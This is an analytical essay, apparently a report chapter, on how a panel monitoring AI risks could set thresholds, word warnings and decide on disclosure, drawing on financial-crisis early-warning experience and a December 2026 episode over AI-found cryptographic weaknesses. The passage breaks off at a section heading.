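Most alarms from even a good indicator are false, because crises are rare. Borio and Lowe's sample has 38 crises in 34 countries over 30 years, or 3.7% of country-years. Suppose crises occur in 4% of country-years, and an indicator catches 70% of them and gives false alarms in 20% of quiet years. In 1,000 country-years, it would catch 28 of the 40 crises and give 192 false alarms in the 960 quiet years. Only 28 of its 220 alarms, or about 13%, would be right.

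A second indicator of the same quality helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both indicators sound an alarm together before 49% of crises (0.7 × 0.7) and in 4% of quiet years (0.2 × 0.2). That makes about 20 hits and 38 false alarms, so about 34% of the joint alarms are right.

Real indicators are not fully independent. Borio and Lowe's credit gap caught 79% of crises and gave false alarms in about 18% of quiet years, while share prices caught 50% and gave false alarms in 15%. If their errors had been independent, requiring both signals would have caught 40% of crises, with false alarms in 2.7% of quiet years. Together they actually caught 42%, but gave false alarms in nearly 5%. If crises occurred in 4% of years, only about a quarter of these joint alarms would be right, instead of the 38% expected with independent errors. AI benchmarks probably overlap even more, because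 many test programming and mathematics.

Whether an alarm with a 13% chance of being right justifies a warning depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm. If the probability of a crisis is *p*, and the harm from one false alarm counts as 1, the expected harm is 20 × *p* from staying silent and 1 − *p* from warning. Warning does less expected harm when *p* is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A panel that follows this rule will often warn when a crisis is 10% or 15% likely, and most of those warnings will be false alarms even though the panel was right to give them.

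The same costs make it possible to compare whole strategies over 1,000 country-years, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| When the panel warns | Crises caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 40 | 0 | None given | 800 |
| Always | 40 of 40 | 960 | 4% | 960 |
| When one chosen indicator gives an alarm | 28 | 192 | 13% | 432 |
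| When both indicators give an alarm | about 20 | 38 | 34% | 446 |
| When either indicator gives an alarm | about 36 | 346 | 10% | 418 |

Warning on either alarm does the least total harm, although nine out of ten of its warnings are wrong. Waiting for both alarms makes the panel look much more accurate, but the extra misses do slightly more harm than the avoided false alarms would have done. The differences among the last three rows are small, and a panel might reasonably accept slightly more total harm if frequent false alarms would make people stop listening. But it would be a mistake to judge a panel mainly by the share of its warnings that come true.

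The ratio of 20 holds only if a warning prevents all of the harm. If it prevents half, a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the probability has to exceed 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, to justify a warning.

### Checking many indicators at once

An AI panel will follow many indicators, and some of them will look alarming by chance. Suppose it checks 20 indicators at each of 12 model releases a year, or 240 checks a year. If nothing unusual is happening and the readings are normally distributed around their trends, 2.3% of them will be at least two standard deviations above trend, which is about 5.5 false alarms a year. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the share drops to 0.135%, or about one false alarm every three years.

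A higher threshold also makes the panel miss more real jumps. If a jump raises an indicator's true value to three standard deviations above its trend, ordinary scatter will still put some readings below that level. The panel would detect the jump 84% of the time with a threshold of two standard deviations, but only half the time with a threshold of three.

Correlated indicators set off alarms in clusters. If scores on ten programming tests all jump after the same release, panel members may think they have ten pieces of evidence when one outlier model produced all ten jumps. The panel could choose three or four main indicators before the year begins and treat the others as reasons to investigate. Retesting a surprising model on new tasks removes errors caused by the original tasks, but it can't show whether one unusually good model marks a change in the trend.

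A panel should also report how many indicators it checked. If one of 20 indicators is two standard deviations above trend, that is much less worrying than the same result from the only indicator the panel followed.

### What an AI panel can use instead of a track record

An AI panel concerned about a catastrophe may have no past cases, and the absence of disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 60 major releases over five years have caused no catastrophe. If each release carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be as high as 4.9%, with 95% confidence. This is just above the level at which the panel should warn if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. Newer models are also more capable than most of those 60, so the real uncertainty is greater.

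Without a track record, the panel can set a threshold in advance based on the harm it wants to prevent. It might announce in January that it will vote on a warning if any model can break into a simulated bank network, without human help, in more than half of its attempts. The announcement would prevent a company from complaining that the panel had invented the threshold to target its model, and prevent members from quietly raising the threshold once a model reached it.

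Such a threshold can still be wrong or go out of date, and a company might train a model to stay just below it. Estimates can also fall on both sides of it, as with Anthropic's public and private figures for the speed-up of its AI research. Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger a vote instead of an automatic warning. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis similarly argue that the credit gap should "inform, rather than dictate" a supervisor's decision.

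Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities in a structured way. Each member could privately write down how likely serious harm is within a year, and the panel could compare the combined estimate with the probability above which a warning would do more good than harm. This method uses evidence that no indicator captures, such as an engineer's opinion of whether a safeguard will hold. But nobody can check whether the members are good at judging such rare events. The panel could score them on questions that resolve within months, such as whether an open-weight model will match a certain result by summer, although skill at these questions may not carry over to predicting disasters.

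How the panel combines its members' estimates can decide whether it issues a warning. Suppose that eight of 12 members put the danger at 2% and four put it at 20%. The average is 8%, which justifies a warning at a cost ratio of 20, but the median is 2%, which does not. A panel that hasn't chosen a rule beforehand will be tempted to choose the one that gives the answer most members already want. When estimates split like this, the panel also has reason to find out what the four know before combining them.

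An AI panel could count near misses, which will be far more common than catastrophes. These would include cases in which an agent got into someone else's system but did little damage, such as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Similarly, the ESRB's expert group counted "would-be" financial crises, and Borio and Drehmann added two episodes of severe financial stress in Britain and the United States to their list.

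The incident count can mislead, because better monitoring raises the number of reports even when the risk stays the same. If companies detect 40% of 25 incidents one year and 80% of 25 incidents the next, reports double from 10 to 20. Small incidents also may not have the same causes as large ones.

Several levels of alert would help more than any of these methods, because the panel could set a separate threshold for each level. A private question to a company does very little harm if the worry is unfounded, so a small probability is enough to justify it. Delaying a product unnecessarily does much more harm. The figures below are invented, but the calculation is the same as before.

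| Level of alert | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company for more information | 500 times | 0.2% |
| Tell the regulator in confidence | 100 times | 1% |
| Issue a formal warning so that others can prepare | 20 times | 5% |
| Recommend delaying or restricting the model | 4 times | 20% |

The extra capital that banks hold during booms is a graded response of this kind. Regulators can start to require it when the credit gap passes 2 percentage points, and can raise the requirement to as much as 2.5 percentage points of extra capital. An early signal can therefore lead to a small and fairly cheap response.

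With graded alerts, recipients may learn to ignore all but the top level, and a panel that dislikes conflict may stay at a middle level when the evidence justifies a higher one. To guard against both, each level should have a stated action and a date by which the panel must raise, lower or renew the alert.

Lowering the alert may require different evidence from raising it. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that the credit gap was the best guide to when banks should build up capital, but that other indicators, such as the extra interest risky borrowers pay, were better for deciding when to release it. A test result might justify raising an AI alert. But the model's score won't fall afterwards, so the panel would have to lower the alert based on evidence about defences, such as how many banks have fixed the flaws the model can find.

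### Whether delays to useful AI should count

Spending on precautions such as extra security staff clearly counts as part of the harm from a false alarm. It is less clear whether the panel should also count the benefits that people lose when a warning delays a useful model.

There are good reasons to count the losses that a delay causes. A model that can find software flaws also helps defenders repair them, so a three-month delay may leave hospitals exposed for longer. Patients may also wait longer for a drug the model would have helped discover. If the panel ignores these losses, a false alarm looks almost harmless and even a tiny risk seems to justify a warning. Economists consider such losses in their own field. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated how much lending a false signal would have prevented, and Alessi and Detken regard it as an open question how much financial instability is worth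 accepting for growth.

The case against counting the harm of delay is mostly that the panel shouldn't be the one to judge it. Experts on AI capability have no special knowledge of the value of faster drug discovery, and much of the evidence would come from companies that want to sell the model. The regulator that receives the warning will also consider the model's benefits, so those benefits could be counted twice. Suppose that including delay makes a false alarm four times as bad. A miss is then only five times as bad as a false alarm, and the probability of danger that justifies a warning rises from about 5% to 17%. A panel that put the probability at 10% would not warn the regulator, even though the regulator might have considered 10% too high.

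The threshold should depend on what the panel is asking for. Borio and Lowe made a similar point about finance, where bank supervisors can arguably act on weaker evidence than a central bank considering an interest rate rise. A warning to banks to repair their software faster need not delay any model, so the panel can leave the benefits of AI out of the calculation. A recommendation to hold back a release directly delays a model, so the panel should count the benefits lost to the delay and publish its estimate.

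Scientific expertise cannot settle how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that is a value judgement. Lawmakers or the responsible minister could set a range for this ratio at each level of alert, for example 10 to 30. They should do so before a particular model is under discussion, because after that everyone will know which ratio produces the answer they want.

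## Wording a warning so that it is acted on

Before 2008, several economists and institutions described parts of the coming financial crisis in print, but hardly anyone acted on what they wrote. Only some of the reasons involved wording, but those are the easiest for a panel to fix when it writes its own warning.

### Warnings before the 2008 crisis

William White and Claudio Borio worked at the BIS, where Borio had also helped to develop the credit-to-GDP gap. In *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, Borio and White (2004) argued that low inflation does not guarantee financial stability, and that central banks should be ready to raise interest rates during a credit boom even when inflation is under control. They had presented the paper in August 2003 at Jackson Hole, an annual meeting in Wyoming, where the audience included many of the leading central bankers who could act on their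 advice.

Central bankers mostly carried on as before. In an introduction to White's *How to Fix Monetary Policy in Advanced Countries* (2023), the blogger Yves Smith gives a second-hand account that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, dismissed White's findings in meetings and that other central bankers followed his lead. White traces the argument back to BIS annual reports from the mid-1990s. By 2005 the BIS had been making it for about ten years, and officials who had ignored it all that time had seen no disaster.

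Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at the same meeting in August 2005. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005), he argued that people who manage other people's money had an incentive to take excessive risks. He warned that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another and a full crisis could follow, which is close to what happened two years later. He asked for closer supervision and for policies that would change managers' incentives.

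Rajan's warning met a cool reception. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005), then a Federal Reserve governor, defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", a general trust in private interest and new technology. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite". In an interview with Walker, *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*, Rajan recalls that people had convinced themselves the cleverest bankers knew how to manage the risks.

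Rajan opened his speech, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), by saying that the views were his own, and Borio and White's paper has a similar disclaimer. No institution backed either warning, and nobody was obliged to respond.

The Bank of England did warn as an institution. From July 2006 its staff organised their stability reports around six "vulnerabilities", such as heavy corporate borrowing and investors' willingness to take risks for little reward. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2007), published in April, warned that banks that made loans in order to sell them could be left holding the loans if buyers disappeared. Buyers disappeared that summer, and in September the mortgage bank Northern Rock needed emergency support.

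But the same report opened with the statement that the British financial system "remains highly resilient". A table showed whether the probability of each vulnerability over the next three years had risen or fallen since July 2006, but not what that probability was. Bank staff explained that the level was much harder to judge than the change. They thought no single vulnerability would do much damage to banks' capital, although several together might. They asked firms for better stress tests and stronger contingency plans, but did not name a firm or set a deadline.

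Even a more sharply worded warning might not have changed what the banks did. The Bank of England (2007) reported in October that its market contacts had also thought risk was underpriced, but were "afraid to stand against the tide" and lose business. John Gieve, the deputy governor, admitted that neither firms nor authorities had foreseen how fast and how fiercely markets would react (quoted in Langton's *Repricing of risk tests resilience of financial system, Bank of England says*, 2007).

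In March 2008 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called Britain's way of issuing warnings deficient. It wanted regulators to send each firm a short covering letter setting out the two or three most important risks for its board to discuss (Hamilton, 2008, *UK Report on Financial Stability Targets FSA and Credit Rating Agencies*). Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, had told the committee that he had "no other policy instrument" than speeches (MPA, *Treasury*).

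### What the IMF told its members

The IMF monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of dangers. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, collects what the IMF wrote before the crisis.

In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, IMF staff wrote that a housing slowdown would probably have only a limited effect on the financial sector. In 2007 they described the main American banks as financially sound. In Iceland, banks had grown from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%, but staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". An internal task force on financial analysis picked the IMF's 2006 report on the United States as an example of best practice.

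The IMF also published the *Global Financial Stability Report* twice a year, and it mentioned many of the right risks, including complex securities that might become impossible to sell. But it described these risks in general terms, did not estimate their scale, and placed them beneath cheerful headlines. Officials in member countries complained to the evaluators of a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization", and asked how they were supposed to respond to risks presented without probabilities or urgency. Many admitted that they had time to read only the executive summaries, so they would have missed a warning in the body of the report.

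### Why the IMF gave no clear warning

The Independent Evaluation Office works separately from the IMF's management. Its evaluators studied internal and public documents, mostly from 2004 to 2007, and covered 39 countries and the European Union. They interviewed IMF staff, board members, national officials and private financial firms, and compared the accounts. They discarded unusual views unless they found further evidence for them. This rule is slightly awkward because the study was about dissenters who had been ignored. The evaluators asked whether the IMF had identified the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile, and acknowledged that hindsight helped them judge this. They did not expect the IMF to have predicted the crisis or its date.

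One cause they named was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group with similar backgrounds not to question its basic assumptions. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would restrain banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis. The staff also deferred to the American and British authorities, who had more data and large teams of economists.

Divisions between departments made this worse. The economists who wrote about individual countries worked apart from those who wrote about global risks, and in one survey almost half of the country economists who responded said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Rajan's own organisation did not follow up his warning, and the evaluators found that nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. Staff told them that most colleagues thought the danger improbable, and that some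 objected to Rajan taking the lead on a subject they considered theirs.

Staff were also reluctant to contradict large members. Several senior people said that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and one said of the biggest shareholders that "you're owned by these governments". The evaluators heard of no open pressure from the United States to change the message, so much of the softening about that country seems to have been self-censorship. Some other large countries did press for gentler language. From 2001 the IMF ran a regular exercise to find vulnerable emerging economies, but left out the advanced ones. Some senior staff said that telling those governments they were on the list would have been uncomfortable. In 2009 staff applied a new version of the exercise to data from 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks, though this result is less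 impressive because they had designed that version after the crisis.

IMF staff accepted the recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and pointed out that most financial experts of all backgrounds had missed the crisis too. They also thought the evaluators had given too little weight to the lack of data on risks outside banks' published accounts. The evaluators replied, fairly convincingly, that in April 2008 the IMF had estimated losses of up to $1 trillion without any new access to data. The staff are right that groupthink was not unique to the IMF, but the failures of outside experts do not explain away the evidence of self-censorship, which comes from the staff's own accounts.

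### No warning, a vague warning and a refused warning

Three different things went wrong before 2008, and they need different remedies.

| What went wrong | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody warned | The IMF's annual reviews of the United States | Protection for staff who disagree, and a person responsible for following up concerns |
| The warning was too vague to act on | The Bank of England's report of April 2007 | A better text |
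| The people addressed understood the warning and rejected it | Borio and White's case for raising interest rates during booms | A duty to reply with reasons |

Better wording is the main remedy only when a warning is not acted on because it is vague. If the addressee has understood the warning and disagrees with it, the panel is wasting its time by continuing to rewrite it.

Rajan's speech is harder to classify. He explained clearly how a crisis could happen, and much of his audience rejected the explanation. But he described the danger as a "low probability but highly costly downturn", and his IMF colleagues seem to have remembered the "low probability" part. Suppose he had said there was a 10% chance of a crisis within three years and that it would cost a tenth of a year's output. The expected loss would then have been 1% of annual output, or about $130 billion for the United States alone.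 Kohn and Summers might still have disagreed, but they would have had to dispute one of the numbers.

### How readers understand words like "likely"

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has tried to make probability words precise by defining them. In its reports "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether readers understand the words this way. They showed more than 200 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's definitions, and others saw the numerical range in the sentence. Readers tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than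 the IPCC intended, and their interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning, whatever their views.

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson repeated the test in 2014 with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence described more frequent heat waves as "very likely". Only a small minority gave a probability above 90%, and most answers were around 70%. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% sees a 30% chance that the event will not happen, at least three times what the IPCC meant. Adding numbers to the sentence again reduced the error.

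The volunteers were mostly members of the public, and officials who read such reports every week may do better. Readers who understand a probability also may not act on it. Still, a number in the sentence clearly conveys a probability better than a table of definitions at the front of the report.

Words are especially unsuitable for expressing the probability of the dangers an AI panel would warn about. A panel may be right to warn of a severe danger at a probability of only 5%, but on the IPCC's scale it would have to call that danger "very unlikely". An official who wanted to do nothing could cite that phrase as a reason.

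### The seven parts of a usable warning

A warning that someone can act on includes the evidence, an explanation of how harm would follow, a probability, a time frame, a named recipient, a requested action, and the findings that would lead the panel to withdraw the warning. The best-known warnings before 2008 each lacked several of these.

| Part | Borio and White, 2003 | Rajan, 2005 | Bank of England, April 2007 |
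|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How harm would follow | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail |
| Probability | None | "Low" | Only whether it had risen or fallen |
| Time horizon | None | None | Three years |
| Addressee | Central banks in general | Supervisors and central banks in general | Firms and authorities in general |
| Requested action | Sometimes raise interest rates in a boom | Closer supervision and better incentives | Better stress tests and contingency plans |
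| Grounds for withdrawal | None | None | None |

The authors were good at the parts that resemble ordinary research, but weaker on those that would have let somebody hold them or their readers to account.

Warnings about AI have similar gaps. In January 2026 British MPs wrote that the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI and exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm" (Mortgage Solutions, *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks*, 2026). The MPs did well to name the three authorities they were warning. But "potentially serious harm" gives no probability or date, so the authorities could agree with the sentence and still think they had plenty of time.

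Grounds for withdrawal matter because people stop paying attention to a warning that never ends, as they may have done with the BIS's after ten years. If the grounds are stated, the addressee also knows what success would look like, and the panel finds it harder to stand by a mistaken warning to save face.

### A vague sentence rewritten

Suppose a panel's first draft reads, "Advanced AI models are becoming better at exploiting software flaws, which could pose significant risks to hospitals." Nobody would disagree with this or have to do anything about it. A usable version, with invented figures and a date of December 2026, might read as follows.

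| Part | Text of the warning |
|---|---|
| Addressee | To the Minister of Health |
| Evidence | In our tests this month, a new model broke into 11 of 20 simulated hospital networks without human help. Six months ago the best model broke into 2. |
| How harm would follow | Criminals will probably be able to download a similar model during 2027. They could use it to lock the patient records of many hospitals at once, and those hospitals would have to turn emergency patients away. |
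| Probability | If hospitals take no new precautions, we think there is a 15% chance that such attacks will close three or more emergency departments for at least a day. Our members' estimates ranged from 5% to 30%. A year ago our estimate was 3%. |
| Time horizon | Before 31 December 2027 |
| Requested action | By 31 March 2027, require every hospital to keep an offline copy of its patient records and to practise restoring them. |
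| Grounds for withdrawal | We will withdraw this warning if 90% of hospitals can restore their records within a day, or if the model breaks into fewer than 4 of 20 newly built networks. Otherwise it will lapse on 31 December 2027 unless we renew it. |

The whole text takes about a minute to read, which suits an official who reads only summaries. The ESRB would class it as a recommendation, not a warning. A panel that may only issue warnings could instead describe offline copies as the precaution most likely to reduce the harm.

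Most of the work went into the probability. The warning replaces "significant risks" with an event that anyone can check for in the newspapers at the end of 2027. It includes the phrase "if hospitals take no new precautions" because the minister may act, and a year without the event would then not prove the panel wrong. It gives the earlier estimate of 3% to show why the panel is writing now.

The model succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, which gives only a rough estimate of its true success rate, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 77%. Even the low end is well above the older model's 10%, so the warning would still be justified, but the panel should publish the interval in an annex.

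### Whether numbers claim too much precision

Many scientists would object to the 15%. The members did not use a formula to produce it, and they have no track record of predicting such attacks. A minister may assume that the number rests on a statistical model, and journalists will quote it without the range. A ministry reluctant to act could also reply that there is an 85% chance of no attack. The Bank of England's staff had similar doubts in 2007, when they reported changes in risk but not its level.

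These are real drawbacks, but leaving out the number doesn't remove the uncertainty. Readers supply their own figures, and the experiments suggest that those figures will differ widely and partly follow the readers' politics. The panel has also already made a rough estimate, since it needed one to decide that the danger justified a warning, and keeping that estimate private only prevents others from questioning it.

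The recipient of a warning often needs much less precision than the objection assumes. Suppose that offline copies and practice runs would cost all the hospitals together €20 million, that an attack would cost €1 billion, and that the precautions would halve that damage, saving €500 million. The precautions are worth paying for if the probability of an attack is above 4%, since 4% of €500 million is €20 million. Every panel member's estimate was at least 5%, so the minister can act without knowing whether the probability is closer to 10% or 20%.

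If the precautions cost €60 million instead, the break-even probability would be 12%, and the members' estimates would range from below it to above it. The panel's ignorance would then matter a great deal, and the panel should tell the minister so. It could also ask for a cheaper precaution first, such as offline copies at only the largest hospitals.

A panel can avoid most of the false precision by using round numbers, giving the range in the same sentence and stating that the figures are its members' judgement. When the members cannot agree on a range, they may still agree on a minimum, such as "at least 5%". In the hospital example, that would be enough to justify the €20 million.

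## Deciding whether to warn in public or in private

Once a panel has written a clear warning, it has to decide who may read it. Publishing the warning puts pressure on the addressee and lets everyone else prepare, but it may also start a panic or help an attacker work out where to look.

### The ESRB's general warning of September 2022

The ESRB adopted its first general warning on 22 September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and published it a week later. Its earlier warnings had all concerned housing in particular countries. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 22 September 2022* (2022) named three severe risks. Companies and households might struggle to repay their debts as energy prices and interest rates rose. Asset prices might fall sharply and leave investors short of cash. Banks might earn less and have more bad loans, when some had not yet dealt with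 those from the pandemic. The board rated the risks from housing, commercial property, large cyber incidents and government debt as elevated.

The board wrote to the ECB in its supervisory role, the three EU agencies for banks, insurers and markets, and national authorities. It asked them to keep or build up banks' extra capital and to watch investment funds more closely. It also urged banks to plan for severe conditions. Banks can read a public warning even though the ESRB cannot formally address one to them.

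The text had some of the weaknesses of the Bank of England's 2007 report. The board said the probability of extreme scenarios had increased, but not how high it was. It also set no deadline and gave no grounds for withdrawing the warning.

Some people seem to have worried about publishing the warning. According to EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning*, EU officials were told beforehand that issuing it carried a risk. The timing was delicate because the Bank of England had begun its emergency bond purchases only the day before.

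No financial crisis followed in the EU, so the warning clearly did not set off the crisis it described. The ESRB's 2024 reviewers concede that some of the risks did not materialise and that the warning's effect is hard to quantify, but they credit it with giving supervisors a common assessment on which to base decisions and helping them push through reforms. As support, they cite a speech about the warning that Christine Lagarde, who chairs the ESRB as president of the ECB, gave in November 2023. The case for its usefulness therefore comes from the board's own chair and senior members, and the reviewers name no decision that would have gone differently without it. Whether it was a false alarm depends on how one counts warnings that people may have acted on.

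### Whether a warning can cause a panic

The fear of panic is reasonable for banks, because a warning can make a solvent bank fail. Suppose a bank has €20 million in cash and €80 million in loans, and owes its depositors €92 million. It can pay the first €20 million of withdrawals in cash. If a warning frightens depositors into withdrawing €80 million, the bank has to raise the other €60 million by selling loans quickly. If the loans sell for 85% of their value, the bank must sell about €71 million of them and loses nearly €11 million. That is more than its €8 million of capital, so the bank fails, which makes the warning seem to have been right.

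Something like this happened to Northern Rock in September 2007. The BBC reported the bank's request for emergency support before the authorities were ready to explain it. Depositors learned that something was wrong but not whether their money was safe, and they queued outside branches the next day. The queues ended after the government guaranteed their deposits.

A warning about a whole system gives people less reason to pull their money out of any one bank. In *Central bank communication on financial stability*, Ehrmann, Fratzscher and Born compared stock markets before and after more than 1,000 financial stability reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks over 14 years. The reports had a significant and sometimes long-lasting effect on share prices, so investors were learning something from them. They also tended to reduce volatility, the size of the swings in prices, whereas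 a panic would increase it. Speeches and interviews had little effect in quiet times but a substantial effect during the 2007–2010 crisis.

This evidence is reassuring about routine reports, which come out on known dates and often in mild language, but less so about an unexpected warning during a crisis, which is more like the speeches. A panel could reduce the surprise by publishing its assessment every quarter, even when it has nothing alarming to report. The ESRB had done some of this in 2022, expressing similar concerns in press releases in March and June.

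### What private warnings achieve

If the ESRB thinks an emergency may be developing, its founding law also lets it send a confidential warning to the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet. The ministers can then declare an emergency, which gives the EU's supervisory agencies the power to make national authorities act. Secrecy makes sense here because announcing a possible emergency could help cause it.

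The law also lets a simple majority of the board issue an ordinary warning, but requires two-thirds of the votes cast to publish it. If all 37 voting members take part, issuing a warning requires 19 votes and publishing it requires 25. The board has also kept warnings private temporarily, holding back each of its three sets of housing warnings for two to three months and telling the countries concerned before it published them.

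The IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, give finance ministers and central bank governors another kind of private warning. G20 leaders asked for this early warning exercise in November 2008. Twice a year, officials from the two bodies privately brief the ministers and governors on unlikely but very damaging events, and on policies that would limit the damage. The two bodies have described their methods publicly, but they keep the findings confidential.

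Outsiders can say very little about whether either channel works. The ESRB's reviewers list only public warnings and give no example of a confidential one to the Council. Nobody outside the closed briefings can compare what the IMF and the Financial Stability Board said with what happened afterwards, or find out whether a minister acted on it.

The main argument for private warnings is that officials can be more candid. The IMF's experience before 2008 casts some doubt on this, because its staff avoided awkward findings about the advanced economies even in internal work. Privacy protects advisers from markets and newspapers, but not from the government they are advising. A panel that warns in private should at least record the warning and the reply, and release both after a fixed period.

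### Why an AI panel has more reason for secrecy

Unlike a warning about bad loans, which doesn't help anyone create more of them, a warning that a model can break a certain kind of software may help attackers. Even if the warning leaves out the method, they learn that looking for it is worth the effort. If the affected software takes two years to replace, they have that long to use what they learn.

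Trade secrets are easier to handle. A panel may need to disclose what an unreleased model can do, which competitors would like to know, but it can usually publish the test result without explaining how the company trained the model.

Warnings can also move share prices. That alone is a poor reason for silence, since investors who did not know about a danger were paying too much. A stronger objection is that panel members, their staff and the addressee could profit by trading before publication. The panel should therefore forbid its own people from trading in the affected companies. It could also publish when stock markets are closed, although this would not help with cryptocurrencies, which trade all week.

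### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

All three concerns arose within a week in late 2026, over AI models that had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secret and proves who sent it. Most web traffic depends on two methods, RSA and elliptic curves. Governments were already moving to "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers. In late November, rumours circulated that AI could break the methods now in use. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that 21 cryptographers had just formed a group to advise on how to disclose such a discovery. Several organisations then made statements in quick succession.

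| Date | Who spoke | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Its models had found a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, but no practical break |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use; operators of the most sensitive government systems should speed up their move to post-quantum methods |
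| 2 December | The NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices | The advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company | People should assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected |
| 3 December | NIST, the US standards agency | It remained confident in the post-quantum standards; it named no affected algorithm |
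| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both had found weaknesses, which were no immediate threat to the public |

The joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on a Saturday, cleared up some of the confusion. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had nothing to do with Anthropic's paper of 30 November and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

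The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to authorise payments. Its price fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 shortly after the Cloudflare posts to about $50,900 the next morning, according to Torpey's *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (2026). Cryptocurrencies together lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that Bitcoin was below $41,000 by early Saturday, about half its level on 4 November. The joint statement barely helped. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say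 the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The warnings probably did not cause all of this. If Bitcoin halved between 4 November and 5 December, it started at about $82,000, so more than half of the fall came before the Cloudflare posts. Selling may also have been rational, since Bitcoin's owners had good reason to worry if the secret weakness affects elliptic curves. Nobody without access to the findings can tell whether they overreacted. Some people took sensible precautions. Within hours, the owners of four Bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year moved their coins to more secure types of address (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

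Experts disagreed about what the agencies meant, as *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into a long-term priority. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that a widely used elliptic curve was broken, at least in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean merely that an attack is easier than it should be. As Soghoian understood it, the people who knew the answer had promised to keep it secret, so they could not correct anyone who was wrong. The Cloudflare executive soon moderated his advice to following the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

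Despite their secrecy, the agencies may also have revealed more than they intended. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA most urgently wanted people to replace and inferred that the discovery was probably an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. He may be wrong, but a foreign intelligence service could make the same inference. Attackers may therefore have gained a useful clue, even though ordinary system administrators got no clear explanation. Knowing which algorithm is weak is still far from knowing how to break it, so withholding the methods seems much easier to defend than withholding the algorithms' names.

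Most of the trouble came from announcing a danger without saying how large it was or where it lay. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an information vacuum filled by "increasingly dire speculation", including fears that banks were days from being vulnerable. Soghoian worries most that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 bug, and take important systems offline. People may also take later warnings less seriously. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, treats the week as part of a familiar pattern around AI breakthroughs.

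The officials had a hard problem. Silence would not obviously have been better, because rumours were already spreading and organisations do need to replace old cryptography. An American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that people did not need to hoard food. Plain reassurance like this would have been more useful on Wednesday than on Saturday.

### A procedure in three stages

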